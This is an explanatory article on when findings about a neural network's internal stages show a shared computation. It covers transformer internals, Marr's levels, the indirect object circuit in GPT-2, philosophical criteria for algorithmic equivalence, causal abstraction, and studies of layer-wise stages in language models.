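# When do findings about a neural network's internal stages show a shared underlying computation?

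## Networks, algorithms and the claim of a shared computation

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs, using both the numbers inside the network and the network's behaviour. Researchers often describe their findings in terms from computer science, saying that a language model works through a question in stages, computes an intermediate result, or performs a particular algorithm. Some go further and conclude that two networks perform the same algorithm, or that one network handles English and French by the same mechanism. Whether such a conclusion follows depends on the kind of evidence and on what "the same" means.

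### From input to output

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The list has several hundred numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. These lists then pass through a series of layers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a standard test case, has 12 layers; GPT-3, from 2020, has 96. After the last layer, the network multiplies the list at the final position by a table of weights called the unembedding. This produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

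The list of numbers that the network holds at a given layer and position is a hidden state. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how one hidden state leads to the next. A layer does not replace the hidden state. It takes the hidden state as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in:

new hidden state = old hidden state + output of the layer

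The hidden state at any depth is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads (12 per layer in GPT-2 small), which work in parallel and move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to each token up to the current one and is said to "attend" to the tokens with high weights. It then copies a transformed version of their hidden states to the current position. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately.

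Layers read from the residual stream and add to it through linear maps, so one could rotate the whole space of hidden states, rotate every weight matrix to match, and get a network with different weights and hidden states but exactly the same behaviour. Comparing the two networks number by number would miss that they do the same thing.

### Function, algorithm and realisation

Suppose two people add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One starts at 1 and adds each number in turn, getting running totals of 3, 6, 10 and so on. The other multiplies 100 by 101 to get 10,100 and halves it. Both arrive at 5,050, and they would also agree for any other end point, so they compute the same function, which maps an end point to a sum. Their algorithms differ because they pass through different intermediate variables. For example, the first person calculates the sum of the first fifty numbers, 1,275,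 along the way, which the second person never does. Either algorithm could be physically realised on paper, in a pocket calculator or in a neural network.

The neuroscientist David Marr made this division standard in his book *Vision* (1982), using a cash register as an example. The top level, which he called "computational", covers what the register does and why. It adds, because the rules shoppers expect (the order of the goods should not change the bill, and buying an item and returning it should cost nothing) define addition. The middle level covers how the register represents numbers and the algorithm it uses to add them, such as adding column by column and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. The levels constrain one another only loosely. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the register on different hardware, and Marr mentions a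 computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden building set, that ran a standard algorithm for never losing at tic-tac-toe.

Behaviour alone can still reveal something about the algorithm, since different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. If neither of the two people above could write a number longer than four digits, the first would still reach 5,050, but the second would get stuck at 10,100. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio used this kind of evidence to study how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. They concluded from perceptual experiments that the brain does not use their first algorithm but uses something close to their second, while their theory of what the brain computes stayed the same.

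*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to neural networks. The weights and units form the bottom level, and the training objective, which for a language model is mainly predicting the next token, helps to define the top. Claims about a shared computation usually concern the middle level, the algorithm, and they go wrong when evidence about another level is used in its place. Equal accuracy on a test is evidence about the function, for example, and different weights are evidence about the realisation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which studies networks that do clock arithmetic, argues that comparisons that mix levels cause much of the confusion over whether networks converge on the same solutions. The labels are unclear even in that paper, which calls its shared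 solution an abstract algorithm but also places it at Marr's computational level.

Part of the difficulty is that an algorithm can be described at different levels of detail. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of stochastic gradient descent, a common method for training networks. Adam is one version of it, and a working implementation of Adam must also specify details such as the learning rate. Two programs can both use stochastic gradient descent but differ in these details, so any formal criterion for sameness has to specify how much detail counts.

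### Tools for looking inside

Some tools, including probes, only observe a network. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states carry information about the property, but the network may not use that information.

The logit lens applies the unembedding to the hidden state at each layer, as if the network ended there, to get a provisional next-token prediction. It requires no training. In GPT-2, the predictions from early layers are often nonsense, but the final answer often appears well before the last layer. The method is less reliable in some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows a case from GPT-Neo-2.7B where it yields nothing interpretable before layer 21. The same paper introduces the tuned lens,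 which applies a correction learned for each layer before the unembedding.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) puts the content of a hidden state into words by copying it into a separate run of the model on a different prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", in place of X. For hidden states taken from the last word of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers, the descriptions moved from Great Britain to the Great Depression and then to Alexander. The rest of the second run can add information, so what the model recovers from a hidden state may be more than the state itself contains.

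Other tools interfere with the network. Ablation disables a component and measures how much performance drops. The simplest way is to set the component's output to zero. Later components may depend on its usual level, however, so researchers often substitute its average output instead. An interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, replaces part of a hidden state with its value from a different input and lets the network continue. In the summing example, the equivalent would be changing the first person's running total from 1,275 to 1,300 halfway through, which would make the answer 25 too high. The same change can't be made to the second person's method because it has no running total.

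A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on a task. Researchers often check a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and seeing whether the behaviour remains.

### The indirect object task

Several studies that compare networks use the same small task. The prompt is a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues chose the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) because it is meaningful English and a short algorithm solves it: find the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

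Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads. Its three main groups correspond to the three steps:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention on "John".
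- Name mover heads attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending to a single name, that name landed among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head.

The circuit fits the three-step algorithm less closely than this list suggests. It also contains two kinds of heads that have no place in the algorithm: backup name movers, which take over the copying only when the researchers ablate the regular ones, and negative name movers, which lower the right answer's score. Wang and colleagues don't analyze the MLPs, although ablating all the MLPs after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task. They also report that the circuit fails their most demanding tests. Whether GPT-2 small "performs" the algorithm therefore depends on how much of this additional computation one is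 willing to ignore.

The task remains in use because it is convenient. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the answer is a single token and so easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, the model gets some prompts wrong, and there is an existing literature to check against. The paper reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small. This is lower than the 99.3% reported by Wang and colleagues, probably because the scoring was stricter, since they only checked which of the two names the model rated more likely.

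### Three different claims

Wang and colleagues make a claim about one network and one named algorithm. To support it, a researcher has to match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network and show that these parts affect one another as the algorithm requires.

Researchers could show that two networks perform the same algorithm by matching both to one algorithm at one level of detail, but the claim can be true even if nobody has named the algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to test the claim directly, without a description of what the networks share. Good performance on the same task isn't enough to establish it, because networks can succeed with different circuits. For example, GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open language models in many sizes, can both do the indirect object task, which is to complete a sentence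 with the right name. According to earlier circuit studies that Sun and Toneva cite, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium use the same circuit for this task, while the Pythia models use a different one that is consistent across sizes.

Researchers also claim that a single network reuses a mechanism across tasks or languages. This is partly a claim about shared components, which do not always imply a shared algorithm. A network could hold two copies of one algorithm in separate heads, one for English and one for French. One component can also serve different algorithms. Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues identified in small transformers, attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which lets the model continue a repeated sequence. In the indirect object circuit, Wang and colleagues found induction heads whose output instead helps to mark "John" as a duplicate.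 Finding the same head active in two tasks is therefore weak evidence that the network solves both in the same way.

### What depends on the answer

Analysing a network is laborious, and larger networks take more work. If a small model and a large one share an algorithm, an analysis of the small one applies to both. On the indirect object task, Sun and Toneva conclude that Pythia-160M could serve as a proxy for Pythia-2.8B, which has more than fifteen times as many parameters. Even a thorough analysis of GPT-2 would not apply to Pythia in the same way.

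The other practical reason to identify a network's algorithm is prediction. Someone who identifies it correctly can predict what the network will do with untested inputs. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a 2023 model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. An observer who had tested only 30-letter lists and concluded that the model counts letter by letter would have wrongly expected it to do about as well on 29-letter lists.

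In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the internal mechanisms of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs. For the indirect object task, they used an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the answer is the first or the second name. They located the part of the hidden state that carries this variable, then changed the sentences. Names from another language lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%, and reworded templates lowered it to 71%.

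To predict whether the model would get a given new sentence right, they moved the variable's value from that sentence into sentences the model already handled correctly, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. With the foreign names, this check scored 0.997 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score based on the model's confidence was 0.767, and a probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.607. Across five tasks, each with two kinds of altered input, the check was the best predictor in eight of the ten cases.

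A network can perform an algorithm on some inputs and fail to perform it on others that look similar to a human reader, so a claim that it "runs" the algorithm should specify the range of inputs. The advantage of Huang and colleagues' check depends on knowing the mechanism well. They had only a partial account of how the model answers unaltered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans many subjects, and on those questions their check did no better than the model's confidence.

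## What would make two computations the same

Two computations can count as the same by five criteria, listed from loosest to strictest: they match in their outputs, in their intermediate values, in how those values affect one another, in how much computing their steps take, or in every detail of how they are built. Two ways of summing the whole numbers from 1 to 100, adding them one at a time or multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result, illustrate all but the last.

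1. Equal outputs. The computations give the same answer for every input, as the two methods do.
2. Equal outputs and intermediate variables. The computations also produce the same values on the way. The two methods now differ, since only the first produces running totals.
3. Equal causal structure under intervention. Changing an intermediate variable also has the same effect in both. Suppose someone writes down all the running totals but gets the answer by multiplying and halving. The totals match those of a person who really adds, but altering one of them would leave the answer at 5,050.
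4. Equal steps and resource use. The computations also take the same basic steps, and so need similar amounts of time and memory. Someone who adds by counting on their fingers now differs from someone who knows simple sums by heart.
5. Equal weights up to symmetry. This applies only to neural networks. Their weights are the same except for changes, such as rotating the space of hidden states, that have no effect on what the network does.

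Even the loosest criterion, computing the same function, is hard to check. Noson Yanofsky points out in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (2006) that no general procedure can decide whether two programs meet it. A language model accepts only finitely many inputs, so in principle one could try them all. But GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token prompts, so researchers compare outputs on a sample.

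Two systems can also produce the same outputs through very different processes. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a machine that answers every number with zero, and another that works out whether the number is prime and then answers zero either way. They compute the same function, although the second does far more work.

The strictest criterion has the opposite problem, because it counts two networks as the same only if they match after a reordering or rotation that leaves the output unchanged. For example, two units in an MLP can swap places without affecting the output if their incoming and outgoing connections move with them. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 such units, which can be ordered in 3,072 factorial equivalent ways. Networks that meet this criterion also meet the other four. But networks of different sizes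 can never meet it, so it would rule out from the start that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium share an algorithm.

### Steps, time and memory

The fourth criterion comes from cognitive science. Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weak equivalence, where a model only reproduces a person's outputs, from strong equivalence, where it also follows the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, he points out that computers do arithmetic in binary and have special operations such as shifting digits, so they get the right answers in a completely different way from a child at school. To tell whether a person and a model take the same steps, one first has to know which operations are basic for each of them. Pylyshyn calls a system's basic operations, together with the way it stores information, its architecture.

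Psychologists can't take a mind apart, so they often use timing to infer how it works. Pylyshyn gives the example of a pocket calculator. If it takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, but adds large numbers as fast as small ones, those timings are a clue to how it computes. If it is especially fast at the logarithm of 1, it may have stored that answer in advance.

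Response times can also mislead. In experiments by Stephen Kosslyn, people memorised a map, imagined looking at one place on it, and pressed a button when they could "see" a second place. They took longer when the places were farther apart, and most researchers concluded that mental images have spatial extent. When Pylyshyn's group instead asked people to imagine a light going off at one place and coming on at another, response time no longer depended on distance. The original delay may therefore have come from what people know about moving across a map, and not from the architecture of the mind.

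*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* takes the more radical position that researchers cannot use processing times and verbal reports to choose between competing models of cognition unless the states in a model correspond to types of brain states. If so, they would have to study mental procedures and the brain together.

For neural networks the situation is almost reversed. Researchers can inspect and change every internal value, but they learn little from running time, because a transformer passes every token through all its layers whether the question is easy or hard. Strong equivalence between a network and a textbook algorithm is also unlikely, since the network's basic operations are multiplications and additions of long lists of numbers, while the algorithm's might be "find the names" and "drop the duplicate". Claims that a network runs an algorithm therefore make most sense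 under the third criterion, which concerns causal structure.

### No criterion for every purpose

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no single definition captures what people ordinarily mean by "the same algorithm". The logician Richard Shore had asked for such a definition in a panel discussion on the future of logic, calling the problem "probably pie-in-the-sky". The definition would have to be an equivalence relation, which sorts all programs into groups so that each program belongs to exactly one algorithm. They consider only simple, deterministic programs that work step by step, but if no suitable relation exists for these, none exists for a wider class either.

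Their main example is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual version divides the larger number by the smaller, repeats with the smaller number and the remainder, and stops when the remainder is zero. For 28 and 10 the remainders are 8, 2 and 0, so the answer is 2. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and needs six subtractions to get from 28 and 10 to 2 and 2. A third version replaces the remainder with the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller. Since 28 is 2 away from 30, this version gets to 2 in its first step and never produces the 8.

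Mathematicians call all three the Euclidean algorithm, although their steps and even their intermediate values differ. But one could reasonably call them different algorithms, for instance because a child who has not learned to divide can only use the one with subtraction.

Comparing the programs in finer detail does not settle whether they are the same computation. If a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, writes numbers as rows of strokes, its natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly. The first two versions can then turn into the same program, and comparing them at this level would miss any original difference between them.

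Whether two programs count as the same algorithm also depends on what one wants to do with the algorithm. Suppose one program computes a long string and another processes it. One could store the whole string and then run the second program on it, or store almost nothing and recompute the string whenever the second program needs the next character. In Blass and colleagues' example, the first method takes time proportional to the length of the input, and the second takes time proportional to its square but uses far less memory. A programmer with plenty of time and memory may regard the choice as a detail, but on a small device it could determine whether the program runs at all. A mathematician who wants to extend an algorithm to new kinds of objects cares mostly about the idea behind it.

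Even for one person with one purpose, "the same algorithm" may fail to be an equivalence relation. Blass sorts exam papers by splitting them into small stacks, sorting each stack by eye, and then merging the stacks in pairs. With 100 papers, this means 32 stacks of three or four. Making the stacks slightly larger or smaller hardly seems to change the algorithm. But with stacks of a single paper the method is pure mergesort, and with one big stack it is pure insertion sort. If sameness were an equivalence relation and each small change preserved the algorithm, these two would be the same algorithm, but textbooks treat them as different.

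This argument relies on the intuition that neighbouring versions are the same, but under a strict enough definition they are not. Behavioural equivalence, for example, requires two programs to have the same states, starting states and transitions. It is an equivalence relation, but it counts the versions of Euclid's algorithm as different, and Blass and colleagues consider it too fine. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) defines another strict relation, for programs that turn one string of bits into another. Programs that are equivalent in this sense always compute the same function in the same number of steps, but meeting both conditions does not guarantee equivalence. The paper offers its definition only as a reasonable approximation of what people mean by an algorithm.

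Neural networks usually match only approximately, so two networks that each match a third may not match each other. If network A agrees with network B on 90% of tests, and B agrees with C on 90%, A and C may agree on only 80%. A 90% threshold would then count A and B as the same, and B and C as the same, but not A and C. Sun and Toneva's notion of equivalence depends on a chosen level of detail. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

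### Rocks, walls and automata

This last definition assumes that we can tell whether a network implements an algorithm. The simplest account is that a system implements an algorithm if we can match its states to the algorithm's states so that, as the system changes, the matched states follow the algorithm's rules. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that nearly everything meets this condition.

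Putnam's argument uses finite-state automata, which are machines with a limited number of states and rules for which state comes next. One example pairs an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Outside influences such as gravity keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in the same physical state twice, and its history divides into seven distinct one-minute stages. If A stands for stages 1, 3, 5 and 7, and B for stages 2, 4 and 6, the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any automaton without inputs.

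John Searle also argued, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program. He conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection was that physical states count as computational only because an observer interprets them that way.

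Chalmers replies that the rock reproduces only a single run. An automaton's rules also cover states it never enters on that run, and a real implementation must go from A to B however it got into A. Nothing guarantees this for the rock. If conditions had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock could have ended up in a state that matches neither A nor B.

However, Chalmers goes on to show that a few simple parts are enough to get around this reply. Any system that contains a reliable clock and a dial with enough positions implements every automaton that takes no inputs. For automata with inputs, a record of all past inputs can replace the clock. The machine that answers every number with zero would therefore implement the prime tester if it had a dial and kept a list of the numbers it received.

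Chalmers solves this by dividing the state into parts. A combinatorial state automaton has several components, each with its own value and its own rule for the next value. A physical system that implements it needs a separate region for each component. It must also respond correctly to every combination of values, including combinations that never occur in normal use. If the components could overlap freely, this extra structure would be lost, and the clock and dial would again be enough to implement the automaton.

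Some false implementations remain possible in principle, such as a system in which each component stores a full record of all the components at the previous step. With three components, the records would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10^47 times as long after 100 steps, so no real system could work this way. Chalmers would still like to exclude such cases, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule, but he leaves the details open. He also maintains, against Searle, that whether a system implements a given automaton is an objective matter, even though an observer may choose which automaton to ask about.

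In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Mark Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result. He argues that, over a limited period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, which is the sequence of states the automaton actually goes through. A neural network's hidden states, recorded on a set of test inputs, are also traces, and algorithms with different rules can fit the same traces. An intervention provides further evidence because it puts the network into a state it would not have reached on that input.

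Oron Shagrir argues in *Computation Implementation Cognition* that one system can implement several automata at once. Chalmers agrees, noting that a single computer can run several programs. Proof that a network implements one algorithm therefore doesn't show that it implements only that one.

### Causal abstraction

Chalmers's requirement that variables occupy separate regions suits a computer better than a neural network, where a single hidden state usually carries several variables spread over many of the same numbers. Geiger, Harding and Icard also require the system to respond correctly to interventions, but they are more flexible about where its variables are.

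They describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. Call the network L, for low-level, and the algorithm H, for high-level. An intervention i replaces one or more of the network's rules, for example by fixing a unit at 0. The definition then uses two maps:

- τ (tau) translates the values of all the network's variables into values of the algorithm's variables.
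- ω (omega) translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the network after the intervention, and Run gives the values of all variables once the computation has finished. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention first and running the algorithm with the translated intervention. Setting the inputs counts as an intervention, so the equation also covers ordinary runs.

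The authors illustrate this with a task that psychologists use to study abstract reasoning in children and animals. The question is whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does, and no if only one of them matches. Write same(x, y) for an operation that gives 1 if x and y are equal and 0 if they are not. The following circuit, M, solves the task for four inputs A1 to A4:

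- B1 = same(A1, A2)
- B2 = same(A3, A4)
- C = same(B1, B2)

A small hand-built network implements M. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first two hidden units compute A1 − A2 and A2 − A1, with any negative result replaced by 0. Both units are 0 if A1 and A2 are equal, and otherwise exactly one is positive. B1 therefore corresponds to whether these two units are equal, and the next two units give B2 in the same way. The output is 0 when the answer is yes and positive when it is no.

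Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Abstraction* that simplifications of this type combine three operations, and all three occur here. The simplification leaves out the second hidden layer, which has no counterpart in M, merges each pair of units into one variable, and assigns the single value 0 to all cases where the two units differ. The extra layer would count against strong equivalence but not against causal abstraction.

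Training doesn't usually produce such a tidy arrangement. In a network that had learned this task from examples, researchers could not match B1 and B2 to separate groups of units, but they found a match after rotating the space of hidden states. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore first allow a translation, a one-to-one recoding of the network's values into new variables. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if some permitted recoding of it simplifies to the algorithm in the way just described. They call this abstraction under translation.

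### Two circuits for one task

How much depends on the word "permitted" becomes clear from another circuit for the same task, M*:

- D1 = same(A1, A2)
- D2 = same(same(A1, A2), same(A3, A4))
- C = D2

D1 is the same as B1 in M, but D2 is already the final answer, which M* computes from all four inputs in one step and then copies to the output. The table shows the values for the inputs (1, 1, 1, 0), where the first pair matches and the second does not.

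| Circuit | First variable (B1 or D1) | Second variable (B2 or D2) | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, normal run | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M*, normal run | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M with B1 forced to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| M* with D1 forced to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The normal runs are identical on this input. Forcing the first variable to 0 changes the output of M, because M then computes that neither pair matches, but it doesn't change the output of M*, where nothing depends on D1. The circuits have different causal structures when judged by these interventions.

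Yet we can turn M* into M by recoding one variable, replacing D2 with same(D1, D2). In a normal run, the new variable always equals B2. In the example, same(1, 0) is 0, which is the value of B2. The recoding loses no information, because applying same to D1 and the new variable gives back D2.

The recoding changes what it means to intervene on one variable. If D1 is forced to 0 and D2 remains 0, the recoded second variable becomes same(0, 0), which is 1, so in terms of M both B1 and B2 have changed. Changing B1 alone requires fixing D1 at 0 and also giving D2 a new rule, under which it is 1 if A3 and A4 differ and 0 if they are equal. With the inputs (1, 1, 1, 0), D2 then becomes 1 and the output becomes 1, as it does in M.

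M* therefore implements M if this double change counts as a legitimate intervention on a single variable, but not if interventions may only fix the circuit's own variables at chosen values. Researchers face the same choice with every neural network. If they allow any recoding, almost any network that performs a task implements every algorithm for it, so they usually allow only linear recodings such as rotations. That restriction would exclude the recoding that turns M* into M, which isn't a rotation.

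Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that M* implements M in a minimal sense, since the recoding lets one control M* completely in terms of B1 and B2. But they think a good explanation should also help predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child has learned the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and the faces are then replaced by arrows. If the child compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results, as M does, the child should succeed as long as they can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If a variable exists only under a contrived recoding, we have no reason to expect this.

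## Common stages across the layers of language models

Language models of different sizes and from different companies seem to divide computation similarly among their layers. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens, middle layers compute what the words mean in context, and late layers select the next token. Researchers can measure this on ordinary text, without choosing a task or an algorithm first, so the evidence covers many models. They can infer much less from it about which algorithms those models use.

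### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted one layer at a time from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. The rest of the network can run without a layer because each layer only adds to the hidden state. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token.

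Most of the damage came from changing layers at either end of the network. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading the probability over a large number of tokens. Swapping the last two layers had the same effect on some models, though not on GPT-2. In the middle, deleting a layer did little harm and swapping two neighbours did even less, which suggests that some layers' operations can happen in either order. If each middle layer needed the previous layer's result, swapping neighbours should usually spoil the prediction. But many tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so the average effect could be small even if a minority of predictions do depend on the order.

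Lad and colleagues then examined 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and proposed four stages:

1. Detokenization. The first layers join tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers goes mostly to the nearest tokens and becomes less local later on. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, one head in layer 2 gathers the pieces of long words such as "refurbishments" at their last token.
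2. Feature engineering. The next layers work out properties of the words in context. A probe had to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences, and it did best around the middle of the network. The logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions there, so the network had the information but had not yet turned it into a next token.
3. Prediction ensembling. From about the midpoint, the logit lens predictions narrow and move towards the final output. "Prediction neurons", which are MLP units that raise the scores of particular tokens, also appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the depth.
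4. Residual sharpening. In the last few layers, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons. When the researchers ran each layer in a late block twice, the final predictions became more certain.

The deletion experiment separates the two ends from the middle, but not the second stage from the third, since models tolerate the loss of a layer in both. The evidence for that boundary comes from probes, the logit lens and neuron counts, which observe the network without intervening on it. The neuron counts also vary a lot between models. In the best-performing Phi models, prediction and suppression neurons were five to eight times as common as in GPT-2.

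Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that one layer can take part in several stages. They also warn that the stages are averages and that the network may process individual tokens differently. The abstract of the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, renames the last stage "residual calibration" and presents the whole account as a hypothesis.

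### Three stages, or two

The number of stages depends on what one measures. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) count three in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In roughly the first 20% of layers, attention spreads widely and mixes information between tokens. From there to about 85% of the depth, the hidden states are compressed, meaning that most of their total size lies along a few directions. Many heads in these layers attend almost entirely to the first token, which effectively switches the heads off. In the remaining layers, the compression disappears and attention becomes sharply focused, often on the current or previous token.

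They trace the middle stage to a single cause. In the early layers, the hidden state of the first token suddenly grows to a thousand or more times its previous length. Let M be the square of its length and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens' hidden states. The strongest direction then accounts for at least this share of the total:

M / (M + R)

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and the first token's hidden state is 1,000 times as long as each of the others. If an ordinary token's squared length is 1, then M is 1,000,000 and R is 99, so at least 99.99% of the total squared length lies in one direction. An intervention in Llama 3 8B confirmed the link: removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token prevented both the compression and the concentration of attention on that token.

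The formula holds for any list of hidden states. If the first token's hidden state is enormous, a network will look compressed by this measure whatever it computes about the other tokens, so two networks can both show the middle stage without sharing any intermediate variable. A more informative finding is that probes for classification work best at 25–75% of the depth, whereas next-token prediction keeps improving until the end.

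Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' three stages also don't match Lad and colleagues' four. Lad and colleagues' boundary at the midpoint, where the model turns towards prediction, falls inside the long middle stage of the three. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues noticed a similar change at the midpoint, but did not count it as a boundary because the first token's hidden state doesn't grow or shrink sharply there.

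Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, find two phases in ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They treat a model's run on a prompt as a graph of connections, with about five million for a 100-token prompt in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer. Starting from the last token in the last layer, they repeatedly add the connection that contributes most, then check how well the model predicts with only the selected connections. About 0.1% of the connections are enough to recover the most likely next token, and most of these are in early layers. Recovering the full distribution takes far more connections, and the additional ones are mainly in later layers. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the small first set covers detokenization and feature engineering, and that the rest covers the last two of Lad and colleagues' stages. However,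 they define their phases by the number of connections selected, not by depth.

### Individual tokens

Averaging over many tokens can make a process look more gradual or uniform than it is. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes early layers as predicting common tokens, because they have little context, and later layers as replacing these predictions. Predictions of function words such as "the" settle early, while predictions of content words and recalled facts need more layers. A smooth average curve could therefore combine tokens whose predictions settle at very different depths.

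In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) switched off the output of attention in the 24-layer model Pythia-410M, from a chosen layer onwards and at every position except the last. They measured how much this changed the model's predictions at two tokens in one prompt, "recognition" and "symbolic". Starting at a later layer tended to change the predictions less, but the effect did not shrink steadily, and its curve differed between the two tokens. They also found that, at the end of two prompts, switching off the MLPs from an early layer onwards pushed the original top prediction thousands of places or more down the ranking, while switching off attention had a much smaller effect.

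Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that attention first mixes context and that MLPs then refine each token separately. The experiment gives only limited support for two distinct stages, because switching off layers from a later starting point disables fewer of them, so the effect would probably shrink even if every layer did the same kind of work. They set no threshold for when a token has settled, and they do not claim that the result holds for other models.

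Their account also seems to conflict with that of Kervadec and colleagues, who associate late refinement with attention. But attention makes up over 99% of the connections they count, so its share is bound to rise as they add more connections. The two studies agree that later layers refine a prediction, but neither establishes how.

### Models that reuse their layers

Looped language models run the same layers several times. If stages depended only on how far a token had travelled through the network, these models should spread the stages over the whole run. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, tested four such models, mainly on school mathematics problems. They measured how widely attention spreads at each layer, how well a probe can identify the right answer, and how accurate the logit lens is.

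In most cases the stages repeated within each loop. Ouro, a looped model trained from scratch, had an attention profile in each loop much like that of an ordinary Llama model from first layer to last. In later loops, its early layers made the hidden states less like a finished prediction, and its later layers then refined them again. A Llama model converted to a looped design kept its original profile. Its unlooped first and last layers handled the beginning and end, and the loop repeated the middle. Ouro is the stronger evidence because the converted model could have inherited its stages from the original.

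The exceptions show how much the match depends on a model's design. Huginn, another looped model, matched no known ordinary model. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to the way it rescales the hidden state at every layer, which prevents the enormous first-token values that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe. Parcae, the fourth model, matched an ordinary model with the same design, but both differed from older language models, probably because of value embeddings, a newer component that gives attention direct access to the original tokens.

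The looped models also showed no consistent compression, although probes still worked best in the middle of each loop. Information can therefore be easy to read without the compression that accompanies it in ordinary models.

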